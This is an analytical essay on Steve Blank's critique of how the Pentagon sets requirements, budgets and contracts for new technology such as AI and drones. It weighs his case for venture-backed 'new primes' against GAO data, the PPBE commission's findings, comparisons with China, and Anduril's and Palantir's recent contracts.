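# Steve Blank's critique of US defense acquisition and the case for new defense primes

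## How the Pentagon buys weapons, and who Steve Blank is

Steve Blank is a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University. Since the 2010s he has argued that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) sets requirements, plans budgets and signs contracts too slowly to field artificial intelligence, drones and other technology that private companies now develop first. He wants the Pentagon to award large contracts directly to venture-backed companies and rely less on the handful of firms that have long supplied most major weapons.

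At the Pentagon, "acquisition" means the whole process of turning a military need into a system that troops use and mechanics maintain. Blank explained in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* (November 2025) that buying is only one step in that process. (The Trump administration has called the Pentagon the "Department of War" since September 2025.) Most of his complaint concerns the other steps.

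### Requirements, money and contracts

Before the Pentagon can buy a new system in quantity, officials have to approve a requirement for it, put money for it in the budget, and sign a contract. Each of these decisions has a separate process with its own staff and timetable.

A requirement is an official statement of what a new system must do. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services write their own. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's highest-ranking officer, reviewed these requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) until the Pentagon abolished that process in 2025. A council of senior officers then validated each requirement or sent it back. The process was meant to stop the services from duplicating one another, make sure their equipment worked together, and give a voice to the regional commanders who fight the wars. Drawing on confidential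 input from 50 leaders in the Pentagon, industry and universities, *Improving Defense Outcomes Through Improved Interfaces Between PPBE, Acquisition, and Requirements* (McGrath, Buettner and colleagues, 2023) found that the council had little or no influence over spending priorities, which meant that a program could have a valid requirement but no funds.

The money comes through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), which the Deputy Secretary of Defense manages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes its four phases:

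- **Planning.** The Pentagon's policy chief turns national strategy into guidance on what the forces should look like.
- **Programming.** Each service proposes how it would spend its money over five years, and a central analysis office reviews the proposals.
- **Budgeting.** The comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, checks the first year of those plans in detail. The result normally goes to the White House in December and to Congress in February.
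- **Execution.** Officials spend the money that Congress has granted and review the results.

For any given year, this work typically begins more than two years before anyone can spend the money. The goal is program-of-record status, which gives a program its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget and therefore lasting funding.

Program managers and contracting officers in each service handle contracting. They work under the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defense supplement, which Blank puts at more than 5,000 pages. A company that contracts directly with the government for a major system is a prime contractor, or prime. The established primes are Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Dynamics, and smaller firms often work for the Pentagon only as their subcontractors.

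Other Transaction Authority (OTA) is a legal power to make agreements outside the regulations. Fortune (2026) explains that it lets the Pentagon move faster with companies that are not traditional contractors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), founded in 2015 to find commercial technology for military problems, looks for such companies.

Congress decides how much of the Pentagon's request to fund, and when. It authorizes programs, appropriates the money, and gives the Pentagon only limited authority to move funds afterwards (McGarry 2022, *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*). It also funds each phase of a system's life separately: research and development, procurement, and operation and maintenance. Officials call these categories "colors of money" and cannot freely spend money from one on another. If Congress has not agreed on a budget by October 1, when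 the fiscal year starts, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's funding and generally forbids new programs.

PPBE descends from the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS), which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961 to fix problems in how the services budgeted. Until then, they had drawn up their budgets fairly independently. By Blank's account, the Air Force built five types of fighter, three generations of bombers and three generations of intercontinental missiles during the 1950s, while the Army bought three generations of its own nuclear-capable missiles. Many of these weapons duplicated another service's. In their rush to buy weapons, the services had also failed to budget properly for operating and maintaining them, or for training people to use them.

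McNamara had used a similar budgeting process at Ford. With his comptroller Charles Hitch, an economist from the RAND Corporation, he made the services plan several years ahead and justify weapons by purpose. Officials could then ask how much bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-based missiles each added to nuclear deterrence, whichever service owned them. Blank told The Cipher Brief in November 2025 that McNamara's approach "made sense at the time" but stopped making sense about 15 years ago. Maintaining and supporting a weapon system has historically cost more than buying it, as McGrath and colleagues point out, so anyone who wants to scrap McNamara's budgeting process still needs another way to make the services count that cost before they buy.

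### From a demonstration to a program of record

Suppose a startup has written AI software that finds vehicles in drone video, and in November 2022 it successfully demonstrates the software to an Army unit. The example starts then because OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and McGrath and colleagues traced what the Pentagon would have had to do from that point to adopt generative AI at scale.

DIU takes an interest, and the startup signs an OTA agreement for a prototype and receives some money. Soldiers try the software and want to keep it. But the startup still has no lasting customer, because the unit that likes the software does not control a budget line that could pay for it across the Army.

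First, somebody in the Army has to write a requirement and get it approved, which can take weeks, months or sometimes years. Meanwhile, other offices ask whether the product is software or a service, and whether the Army should run it as a program or just sign a contract. They also ask how to test it, whether it may go on the military network, and who is liable if it makes a mistake. These questions are reasonable, but nobody has the answers ready for a new kind of product.

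The budget calendar was another obstacle. Fiscal year 2023 had begun in October 2022 and its budget was already fixed, while the plan for fiscal 2024 was well into the approval process. The first budget that could include the software from the beginning was therefore fiscal 2025's, with money available in October 2024 at the earliest, 23 months after the demonstration. If Congress opened that year with a continuing resolution, the startup would wait even longer.

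Officials can try to get money sooner by moving it from another program, which they call reprogramming, but in practice they have little room to do so. McGarry records that defenders of PPBE cite this power, among others, as evidence that the system is more flexible than its critics allow. But one participant in the study by McGrath and colleagues put the Pentagon's general authority to transfer funds at $4 billion in a budget of $855 billion, under half of one percent. Another complained that getting a request through four congressional committees in time was almost impossible. Officials also need a requirement to justify moving the money, but to write a sensible one for a new technology, they first need money for experiments. This circularity seems particularly bad for AI.

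The colors of money also cause trouble for software. A tank goes through research, then production, then maintenance, but software updated every week is in all three phases at once, so a program manager has to decide which account pays for which update. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to study the process, concluded that digital technology no longer fits these industrial categories. It proposed replacing PPBE altogether and letting some new programs start under continuing resolutions.

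The gap between a successful prototype and a program of record is called the "valley of death", and a startup can run out of money in it. Trae Stephens, co-founder of the defense company Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, gave the usual figures in a joint interview with Blank that Federal News Network published shortly before the Biden administration took office. He said that getting from a pilot to a program of record takes five years, while a startup has to raise money about every 18 months and show its investors progress each time. On those figures, a startup would need three more rounds of investment before it had a secure customer.

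Stephens offered no data for his five-year figure, and he both sells to the Pentagon and invests in companies that do. But the problem does not depend on that figure. If the startup raised money in the month of its demonstration, it would need more by about May 2024, five months before the earliest regular budget money could arrive, even if the requirement went through quickly and Congress passed a budget on time. An AI company's product may also become outdated while it waits. Blank (2026) warned in *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival* that advances in AI are turning much of what startups have built into a commodity, so some are trying to raise money for a business that is already partly obsolete.

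An established prime can wait out the same delay more easily because it has other contracts. Blank (2025), in *When Sh!t Hits the Fan*, noted that existing contractors have teams of people tracking budgets and contracts, while most startups have no idea where to begin. But established primes can also struggle to cross the valley of death. McGrath and colleagues give the example of Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which needed senior officials to step in before it could go from successful prototype to program of record.

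OTA agreements speed up contracting, but they do not create a budget line. When Hale and Lord presented the PPBE commission's findings to the Senate, they said that even substantial reform of requirements and acquisition would not be enough unless the Pentagon also changed how it allocates money. Blank estimates that a weapon takes 8 to 16 years to get from need to delivery.

### Blank's career, method and financial ties

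Blank came to defense acquisition late. He dropped out of college, joined the Air Force, and in 1974 went to Thailand, where he repaired electronic warfare equipment. *Steve Blank trying to help DOD get acquisition right* (Bold, 2018), a profile for an Army magazine, reports that his job there was to fix things fast, with few rules. At his next post, a Michigan base with nuclear-armed bombers, everyone followed the technical manual. Blank thinks both approaches were right. He told the magazine that he understood only decades later how innovative the work in Thailand had been. He now argues that the US military improvises brilliantly in war and turns back into a bureaucracy when it comes home.

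Blank moved to Silicon Valley in 1978 and spent 21 years at eight startups, one of which supplied military intelligence systems. In *About Steve*, he counts two outright failures, one big success and several "base hits". The big success was E.piphany, a software company he co-founded in his living room. He retired in 1999 and began to think about why most startups fail.

Blank concluded that founders build a product before they find out whether anyone wants it. The remedy became known as the Lean Startup method, after a 2011 book by his student Eric Ries. Founders write down their guesses about who the customer is and what problem that customer has, then test them on at least 100 potential customers and other people with a stake in the problem. Next they build the smallest thing that will teach them something, show it to users, and improve it or change direction. Traditional defense contracts,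 by contrast, fix the full list of features before development begins.

Blank got into defense through Peter Newell, a retired Army colonel he met in 2011. Newell had run the Rapid Equipping Force, a unit that sent equipment to soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the two men concluded that they had developed the same method independently. One of Newell's examples concerns fuel for remote outposts in Afghanistan, where supply convoys risked ambush and roadside bombs. Newell asked what the fuel was for, rather than settling on the obvious idea of delivering it by drone. He found that a lot of it went to recharging batteries and running radios, so solar cells and more efficient generators could remove much of the need for deliveries.

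The Rapid Equipping Force was impressively fast. In March 2015 Blank reported that it took an average of 111 days from request to delivery, using a ten-line form where the normal process demanded a requirements document of over 100 pages. The comparison is slightly flattering, because the unit had its own budget and permission to take shortcuts, and it mostly bought things that already existed. It bypassed the three processes, which is easier than making them work for the whole Pentagon.

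Blank created Hacking for Defense with Newell and Joe Felter, another retired colonel. In the Stanford class, first taught in 2016, students apply the method to real military problems. By his count in late 2025, the national security classes he helped create had spread to more than 60 universities. In 2020 he joined the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management. He resigned that December, after the first Trump administration dismissed about half of the board's members. In his resignation letter, Blank (2020) wrote that the administration was replacing them with political partisans. He co-founded Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation in 2021 and joined the Navy's science and technology advisory board in 2023.

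Blank has worked in startups but knows the Pentagon mostly as an adviser and teacher. He told Bold in 2018 that he was "not an expert in government requirements and acquisition", and he agreed that ordinary contracts suit some purchases. A pistol is one example, because its purpose is already known.

He has also had a financial interest in the changes he recommends. In August 2023, Semafor's *Steve Blank laments the state of U.S. defenses* (2023) reported that he advised Anduril and was an investor in Shield Capital, a venture fund that, by its own description (Shield Capital, 2022), backs companies in AI, autonomy, cybersecurity and space. Anduril and the kinds of companies Shield Capital backs would gain if the Pentagon took his advice. Whether he still has either tie is unclear. His own biography, with entries up to 2025, lists an advisory role at the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials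 but mentions neither Anduril nor Shield Capital. The Gordian Knot Center's *Steve Blank* page names no companies, and the author's note in *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War* (Blank, 2026) says only that he consults for "the National Security establishment".

The circle is also small. Shield Capital's managing partner, Raj Shah, is a former director of DIU, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Raj Shah* page, and taught a Stanford course on technology and modern war with Blank and Felter. He also served on the PPBE commission, according to the Stimson Center. He was one of 14 members, so his role is hardly a reason to dismiss its findings, but the commission's criticism of the budget process is a little less independent of Blank's than it first appears.

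## Why Blank thinks the Pentagon cannot field AI in time

Blank argues that commercial companies now lead in AI, drones and other technologies the military needs, that these technologies change far faster than the Pentagon fields new systems, and that the Pentagon's own process causes the delay. The last claim is the hardest to establish, and most of his proposals depend on it.

### Who leads in the technology

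Blank made the case for commercial technology in *Lessons for the DoD* in May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A satellite image of Ukraine he had seen online came from Capella Space, which began as a student team in his Hacking for Defense class and by then had seven satellites in orbit. After a Russian cyberattack on a satellite that supplies internet across Europe, SpaceX shipped thousands of Starlink dishes and got Ukraine back online. Ukrainian troops were using startups' drones to carry supplies and find threats. Blank concluded that the primes and the federal laboratories no longer lead in AI, autonomy, drones, semiconductors or biotechnology, and he counted commercial access to space among the technologies now changing the balance of power. He also noted that private investors had put $300 billion into new American ventures the year before, though that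 figure presumably covers startups of every kind, most of which make nothing for military use.

The Commission on PPBE Reform agreed that defense laboratories and contractors no longer lead technological change as they did during the Cold War. But a company can lead in a technology without being able to turn it into a weapon. Most of what Blank listed from Ukraine already had civilian customers: satellite pictures, internet service, portable cell towers, and small drones. He acknowledged that large contractors' equipment was also part of the effort.

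He also made exceptions for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, which he would leave to federally funded research centers because commercial companies do not cover them. These exceptions are important because long-range missiles, including hypersonic ones, are China's greatest success, according to RAND analyst Christian Curriden's testimony to a congressional commission, *The Chinese Acquisition Process* (2023). Even if the Pentagon were excellent at buying commercial technology, it would still need somebody to build hypersonic missiles. For AI itself, Blank's premise looks sound.

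### How long the Pentagon takes

In November 2025 Blank broke the old system into stages, from the writing of a requirement to the delivery of a weapon. His figures, in years, add up as follows:

| Stage | Simpler system | Complex system (aircraft, ship, spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Work in the services' laboratories | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Prototypes by the chosen vendor | 3–4 | 3–4 |
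| Production and delivery | 1–2 | 5–10 |
| Sum of the stages | about 8–13 | about 12–21 |

Blank puts the total at 8 to 16 years. The lower end matches his stages, but the upper end matches neither column. In 2022 he had written that the average major program takes "anywhere from nine to 26 years", although an average should be a single number. He wanted a process that works at "commercial speed", meaning 18 months or less, and called that ten times faster than the existing one. Ten times 18 months is 15 years, which falls within both his ranges.

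The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better numbers in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July. The report includes 75 major programs. Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and expected to take 149 months. GAO's headline figure of "over 12 years" seems to correspond to this forecast. The forecast leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of extensive delays, so GAO expects it to rise.

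GAO measures from the formal start of a program, while Blank measures from when somebody writes down a need. If a program starts at roughly the point where the Pentagon picks a vendor, GAO's 11 or 12 years should be compared with only the last two stages in the table, which total 8 to 14 years for a complex system. Adding the 4 to 7 years that Blank allows for requirements and laboratory work to GAO's figure gives 15 to 19 years from need to first use. This estimate is rough because stages overlap and programs start at different points, but it suggests that Blank's 8 to 16 years may be too low for large weapons.

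Neither set of figures is about AI. GAO's major programs include submarines, bombers and missiles, and a program normally qualifies if it costs more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. The Pentagon has quicker routes for other purchases. One of them, the "middle tier of acquisition", allows five years for a prototype or for fielding. Another is for software, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told officials to prefer it for software in weapon systems.

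The wait for money is better evidence for Blank's point about AI. Acquisition Talk's *Does DoD not actually want startups to win programs of record?* (2022) quotes a 2022 podcast interview in which he said that paperwork takes two to three years to get from one end of the Pentagon to the other. A startup ships two or three products in that time. McGrath and colleagues' budget calendar shows a similar delay, with 23 months between demonstration and funding. A two-year wait is long enough for AI software to become obsolete, even if the Pentagon never takes 12 years to buy it.

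### Is the process to blame?

Blank's explanation starts with the Pentagon's habit of specifying every feature in advance, which engineers call "waterfall" development. In a 2020 interview that Eric Lofgren published in *Transcripts to the Acquistion Talk episode with Steve Blank*, Blank said that the contractor may not change the approved list of features, and that engineers work for years to deliver a product that meets the needs of the year the list was written. Any later change, he said, requires another large contract.

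Blank argues that the Pentagon's acquisition method works only if officials can predict the future and already know what every user needs. The budget process makes this worse because officials have to secure funding years before they know what they are buying. In 2025, Blank wrote that the system rewarded people for following rules and split responsibility among so many offices that speed of delivery "was on no one's priority list". He wants the Pentagon to develop weapons using the Lean Startup method instead.

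The Government Accountability Office (GAO) largely agrees with Blank. It found that the Pentagon still fixes cost, schedule and performance targets before design begins and then measures programs against them. Successful companies let requirements change as they learn what works, and keep checking whether the product is worth further investment.

The best example in its assessment is the new ground control system for GPS satellites. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. GAO had found in 2019 that the program was not taking in users' feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up. This closely resembles the failure Blank describes, and the program is largely software.

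But GAO also found that some delays come from immature technology, which better paperwork would not fix. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the five-year middle tier with technology that was not ready. The Army took seven years to identify which of its XM30 infantry vehicle's technologies were critical. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO therefore wants the Pentagon to require mature technology at the start, or to develop the immature parts separately.

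That is a new rule, whereas Blank mostly wants fewer rules. He wrote in 2022 that "these are not problems of technology", which seems too strong, because shortening a requirements document doesn't make an unfinished sensor work. GAO's finding is partly about process too, since putting a half-finished technology on a five-year schedule is certainly a management mistake.

The Army's augmented-reality headset fits Blank's argument poorly. Microsoft adapted it from a commercial product, and the Army developed it through the middle-tier acquisition pathway, yet GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites it as an example of how the costliest programs have wasted billions, often without giving troops anything usable.

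### The F-35 and the Ford-class carrier

Blank's method comes from software startups, so large weapons are a hard test for it. In the 2020 interview, he applied it to two of the hardest cases, the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. He said the programs had taken so much of the country's time and money that you would think the Chinese had run them. He expected both to be great systems eventually, but complained that nobody had identified the riskiest parts and tested them step by step. He asked why nobody had built a "minimum viable product" of the carrier's elevators, meaning the simplest version that users could try.

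The elevators that carry bombs and missiles up to the flight deck are a good example. Engineers can build one on land, where a failure costs little, and run it for months before anyone installs it in a ship.

Nobody can build a small, simple aircraft carrier, show it to sailors and then change direction. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate shows how expensive it is to keep changing a ship under construction. After years of unstable design, the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two in November 2025. GAO had recommended that the Navy consider finishing the design before starting the second ship. Most of the iteration on ships therefore has to happen in computer models and on test rigs. GAO found that leading companies similarly refine complex hardware designs through repeated modeling and testing before they produce a first version.

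The F-35 is harder to judge. In his notes on Acquisition Talk's interview *Revamping the way we think about defense with Steve Blank*, Lofgren pointed out that the aircraft already has many dozens of versions, each with slightly different production and maintenance procedures, so the Pentagon got a lot of variation without the benefits of planned iteration. He thinks that, with hindsight, the Pentagon could have afforded to build competing prototypes from subsystems that evolved over time. That is plausible, but nobody knows what such a fighter would have cost or when it would have arrived. The case for iterating on the aircraft's software is stronger. Lofgren noted that engineers had already set up a decades-old F-16 so that programmers could update its software continuously.

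Iteration would probably have helped with parts of both programs, but it would not have delivered either in 18 months. Blank's deeper objection is that carriers and crewed fighters are the wrong things to build, since an enemy can concentrate on a few expensive targets. He would rather have large numbers of cheap systems, and compared a few dozen large satellites with the 44,000 that SpaceX planned for Starlink. He may be right, but that is an argument about how to fight, and a better acquisition process could just as easily produce better carriers and crewed fighters.

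### Does China buy faster?

Blank wrote in 2025 that China had built "a much more agile system" that delivers weapons in a fraction of the time. American officials have also said China is faster, but their estimates differ. In 2018 the Pentagon's research chief, Mike Griffin, said the United States took 16 years on average to get from an idea to a working capability and China took fewer than seven, which makes China a little over twice as fast (Acquisition Talk, *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles*, 2021). In July 2022 the Air Force's contracting chief said China was five to six times as fast, according to The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official*. The official offered this figure "anecdotally", as quoted in Lofgren (2022), *China's weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States*.

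Curriden disputes the comparison, finding that China generally takes 10 to 15 years to produce a new large platform, about as long as the United States. The Y-20 transport aircraft took about 17 years, and the J-15 carrier fighter took 11 to 13 even though it was a very high priority. The DF-17 hypersonic missile may have taken less than ten, but that is hard to verify. He thinks public sources don't contain enough information to determine which country is faster.

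The Chinese system doesn't look especially agile in his description either. For most major weapons, the military can buy from only one state-owned company. Contracts have traditionally guaranteed that company a 5 percent profit whatever its costs, and the company has traditionally paid the salaries of the officers who inspect its factories.

China does iterate, sometimes by buying small numbers of an unsatisfactory first version, as with the Type 052 destroyer, and waiting for a better one. This shows that Blank's method can work in some form for large hardware, but over decades. Curriden thinks China's greatest strength is its willingness to keep paying for the same ambitious projects through years of failure. The J-20 stealth fighter, for example, dates from around 1998. This persistence is nearly the opposite of a startup's habit of changing direction every few months.

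Curriden looked mainly at large platforms, because they are easier to follow in public sources, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to software or upgrades. Most of the programs he examined also began before Xi Jinping's military reforms. So his testimony weakens Blank's general claim about China but provides little evidence about AI.

Some evidence supports Blank on AI. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that Georgetown University researchers reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found many AI projects with short timelines, which they described as fast and fairly cheap experiments. But orders for experiments don't show that troops ever used the results, and China may have its own valley of death between experiments and fielded systems.

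Even if China is faster, its acquisition process may not be the reason. In *A Comparative Analysis of Choices and Trade-Offs in U.S. Department of Defense*, Predd, Peters and colleagues (2026) suggest that much depends on leaders' choices about which problems to put first, whether to fund those priorities, and how much extra cost or lost performance to accept in order to finish sooner. They propose to test this by comparing pairs of American and Chinese programs.

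The Pentagon has fielded equipment quickly before. National Defense's *Experts Make Their Picks for Acquisition Reform Litmus Tests* (2026) describes how senior leaders pushed mine-resistant vehicles through the system when troops urgently needed them. Blank could fairly reply that a process is bad if a senior official has to force each purchase through it.

### Congress, money and oversight

The Pentagon cannot fix all of this by itself, because Congress controls the money. The Commission on PPBE Reform interviewed more than 400 people, and one of their most consistent complaints was that the budget process lacks agility. This supports Blank, but the commission also blamed late budgets and long continuing resolutions, which reorganizing the Pentagon would not prevent. It noted that officials must commit operating money within the year, which can lead them to spend it on low-priority programs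 before it expires. It also found that the central offices that analyze budget choices have too little capacity, so in one respect the Pentagon may need more analysis than it gets now.

The commission also thought PPBE had strengths. The process makes officials consider costs over several years, as McNamara intended, and gives many people a say, which helps the Pentagon defend its proposals before Congress. The commission's proposed replacement for PPBE, the Defense Resourcing System, would keep these features and congressional oversight, while tying budgets more closely to strategy and giving officials more freedom to move money once they have it. Blank, by contrast, said in the 2022 podcast interview that reforming PPBE would take far too long. He called for a separate organization, with different people and processes, to turn commercial technology into fielded systems.

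Lofgren shares much of Blank's frustration but disagrees about the cause. Blank put much of the blame on the primes and their lobbying. In a 2022 reply on Acquisition Talk, Lofgren wrote that the primes are not the real problem because they respond to the Pentagon's requirements and rules. He also thinks lobbyists don't need to turn Congress against flexible funding, because the members who control appropriations sincerely doubt that the Pentagon, which has let them down before, will field anything usable that way. They therefore insist on full funding plans and the traditional documents, which Lofgren agrees make it impossible for startups to succeed.

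If he is right, Congress will give the Pentagon more freedom in how it spends money only after the Pentagon has delivered some working systems, but the Pentagon needs some of that freedom to deliver them. Blank acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2022, when he wrote that the Pentagon could not solve the problem alone and that Congress would probably have to act. Lofgren would start by giving each existing buying command the authority to make decisions and responsibility for the results, and letting the commands compete.

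## The case against the established contractors and for new ones

Lofgren thinks the primes respond to the Pentagon's rules, while Blank thinks they profit from those rules and therefore defend them. In the 2020 interview on Acquisition Talk, Blank described a contractor that bids low to win a new system and makes its money on later changes and upgrades. A fixed list of features suits that contractor. It has little reason to build a weapon that improves with software updates, as a Tesla does, and Blank thought a prime that tried to build one would go broke or lose the deal.

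### Do the primes block change?

Testing this account directly would require comparing what primes earn on first sales with what they earn on upgrades. The nearest substitute is data on contract types. The Cipher Brief's *The Neoprime Club* reports that nearly all of Palantir's and SpaceX's contracts set a fixed price, as do 65 to 80 percent of Anduril's. Its two writers' investment groups have backed companies including Anduril. Under a fixed price, the company pays for any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a profit, so the contractor has less reason to keep costs down. General Dynamics has also moved toward fixed prices, but the article reports no clear trend at the other primes.

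These figures suggest that the new companies accept more risk, but they don't settle Blank's point, because a company with a fixed-price contract can still underbid and charge for changes afterwards.

Lofgren's example on the primes' side is the F-20 Tigershark, a fighter that Northrop made effective, cheap and very easy to maintain, but that the Pentagon didn't want. A prime that offers something better than the government asked for risks losing a winner-take-all competition, so it builds what the government specifies. This fits Blank's description of how primes behave but holds the buyer responsible. It is also a problem for Blank's remedy, because if officials keep rewarding low first bids, a venture-backed company will have to bid low too.

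Blank's other charge is that primes lobby against newcomers. In May 2022 he reasoned that the Pentagon's budget is essentially fixed, so any money for a new supplier has to come from an old one. His evidence was what happened to DIU. A House task force had recommended giving the office ten times its budget, but Congress cut the budget by 20 percent, and DIU's director resigned in frustration. Blank blamed entrenched interests. He also wrote that nobody above DIU in the Pentagon would fight for it, which could explain the cut without any lobbying.

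A year later, Blank, Felter and Newell, in *Reorganizing the DoD to Deter China and Win in the Ukraine*, called the primes and their lobbyists "saboteurs". The later growth in DIU's budget makes that hard to believe, at least in its strong form, because if the primes were trying to starve DIU, they failed. Blank, in *The Department of Defense Is Getting Its Innovation Act Together* (January 2024), recalled that DIU had once had just $35 million and reported that House appropriators were proposing $1 billion for fiscal 2024. Mela Louise Norman, a venture investor and former Pentagon official, wrote in *Defense Tech’s Big Test* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, that DIU's budget grew about tenfold between fiscal 2021 and 2024.

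The total budget isn't fixed either. Norman puts the fiscal 2027 request at $1.5 trillion, and when spending grows that fast, a startup can gain without a prime losing anything. The argument is stronger within a single service. In 2024 Blank noted that the services had no procurement money for Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, and would have to take it from existing programs. Contractors on those programs would have a reason to object.

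### Blank's remedies, 2020 to 2024

Blank's first, modest proposal came in the joint interview with Federal News Network, where he and Stephens asked for an innovation fund with shorter deadlines that would perhaps lend startups money to survive the valley of death. Stephens complained that the Pentagon was spreading hundreds of millions of dollars across small awards that almost never led to large-scale production.

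Berkenstock and Chung argue in *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, a Hoover Institution essay, that innovation money alone will not create a new defense industry. They want the officials who run large programs to have a positive reason to work with young companies on programs of record.

By 2022 Blank had reached a similar view. He told the Pentagon to pick winners and stop giving out "door prizes". He argued that contracts should exceed $100 million, so that good venture-backed companies would bother to compete, and that the government should also lend to startups. He wanted DIU to grow tenfold and half of the Pentagon's research and engineering budget to go to commercial sources. Anduril had just won a $1 billion follow-on contract, and he wanted many more such contracts.

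Blank said the Pentagon would know it had succeeded when new entrants ran a significant number of its major programs. That seems like the wrong measure, since it depends on which companies get the money, not on what troops receive. Berkenstock and Chung would instead count the new capabilities that reach troops.

In 2023 Blank and colleagues extended the equal split to acquisition. Half of the budget and resources would go to traditional production and half to new shipyards, drone factories and other plants that could make cheap systems by the thousand. They also proposed a new under secretary for commercial innovation and private capital. It isn't clear how much money they meant to split. The Pentagon's central acquisition office has its own budget, but the military services control most of the money for weapons. Splitting the office's budget wouldn't change much, while splitting all procurement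 would give new companies far more work than they have ever handled.

Blank made the most radical version of his case after Donald Trump's election victory in 2024. His model in *How to Fix a Broken Defense Department to Beat China and Russia* (Blank, 2024) was Vannevar Bush, the engineer who persuaded President Roosevelt in 1940 to let civilian scientists develop weapons. Bush's organization, later called the Office of Scientific Research and Development, quickly built prototypes of radar, rockets and electronic warfare equipment.

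Blank's new office would handle AI, drones, space, biotechnology, networking and cyber, and it would favor inexpensive systems with useful lives of three to ten years. It would write prototype requirements on behalf of the regional commands and station staff with them. It would choose products for quality and speed rather than the lowest price, and it would guarantee the winners a production contract, so that startups among them would no longer face the "valley of death" between prototype and production.

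Bush is an awkward precedent for new primes, though. By Blank's own account, his office used existing contractors to mass-produce what it had designed.

Blank could think of only five people to lead the new office: Elon Musk, Stephens, the financier Stephen Feinberg, Raj Shah and former DIU director Mike Brown. Musk runs SpaceX, Stephens co-founded Anduril, and Shah manages a fund that invests in defense startups. So at least three of the five had a stake in companies that might compete for the guaranteed contracts, and Blank proposed no safeguard against these conflicts of interest.

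Blank still saw a role for the established primes. The services would continue to run long programs that need decades of support, presumably including aircraft carriers and crewed fighters, and the primes would remain the main suppliers for them. Primes would also supply subsystems and integrate other companies' technology, and he suggested Lockheed Martin and Anduril as a promising pair.

Blank's January 2022 article *What's Plan B?* gives the clearest picture of what the new companies would build. It paraphrases the ideas of Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then head of the Office of Naval Research. The Navy's ships are nearly all large, expensive and slow to build, so if China has found a way to destroy carrier groups, the Navy has nothing to fall back on. Selby wanted to test "the small, the agile, and the many", meaning formations of up to thousands of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the surface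 and underwater. Blank compared this with the 1930s, when the Navy put most of its money into battleships but also built some aircraft carriers and submarines. The Navy could still fight with those after Japan sank or damaged the battleships at Pearl Harbor.

Panter (2025), a former Navy officer, doubts in *A Skeptic’s View of the Hype Machine and Business Model* that such vehicles would work well against China. Panter points out that Ukraine could launch drone boats from its own shore over short distances, whereas in the Pacific large crewed warships would have to carry them into range. That is a good objection to replacing the fleet with drones, but a weaker one to Selby's plan, which would keep the fleet and test the alternative at sea before relying on it.

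### The record of Anduril and Palantir

On paper, Anduril has had a very good 2026. In March the Army gave it a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion. The agreement merges about 120 separate contracts, according to Wandzilak's *The Buyer Changed* (2026), an article for a venture capital firm. In June the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to let drones, air defenses and vehicles share information (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). In October the Army added a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

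These figures are ceilings, and the Army can order much less. Even the full $20 billion would average $2 billion a year, less than half of one percent of the Pentagon's contract spending.

The new companies still have a tiny share of defense contracts and have not displaced the old primes. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that 100 leading defense startups won $4.3 billion in awards in 2025. The Pentagon commits over $450 billion to contracts each year, and the five largest primes received 30 percent of that money in 2024, about thirty times as much as the startups. The startup total presumably leaves out Palantir, which is publicly traded, so it somewhat understates the new primes' business.

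Most prototypes also don't lead to production. FitzGerald cites GAO's finding that only 14 percent of 450 DIU prototype awards made from 2016 to 2023 had led to production. But the figure was 51 percent for completed prototypes, and the true rate may be higher because the Pentagon doesn't track prototypes that lead to ordinary contracts.

Anduril's best result so far is the FQ-44 Fury, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. The Air Force awarded the prototype contract in April 2024 and the production contract in June 2026, months ahead of schedule, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. Anduril says this is the fastest a fighter has moved from a prototype contract to a production contract in more than 50 years. In July an FQ-44 carried out a complete simulated strike with an inert missile.

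This supports Blank's view that the Pentagon can move faster. It is weaker evidence for new primes, because General Atomics, which has made military drones since the 1990s, won a production contract for its own aircraft on the same day. How the Air Force ran the competition may have mattered more than who financed the companies.

On a smaller scale, Palantir beat RTX to a $178 million Army contract for TITAN, a mobile station that gathers and processes targeting data. According to The Cipher Brief, Palantir delivered it on time and within budget. Palantir also works with Anduril on NGC2, where its Foundry software helps move data between soldiers in the field and the cloud.

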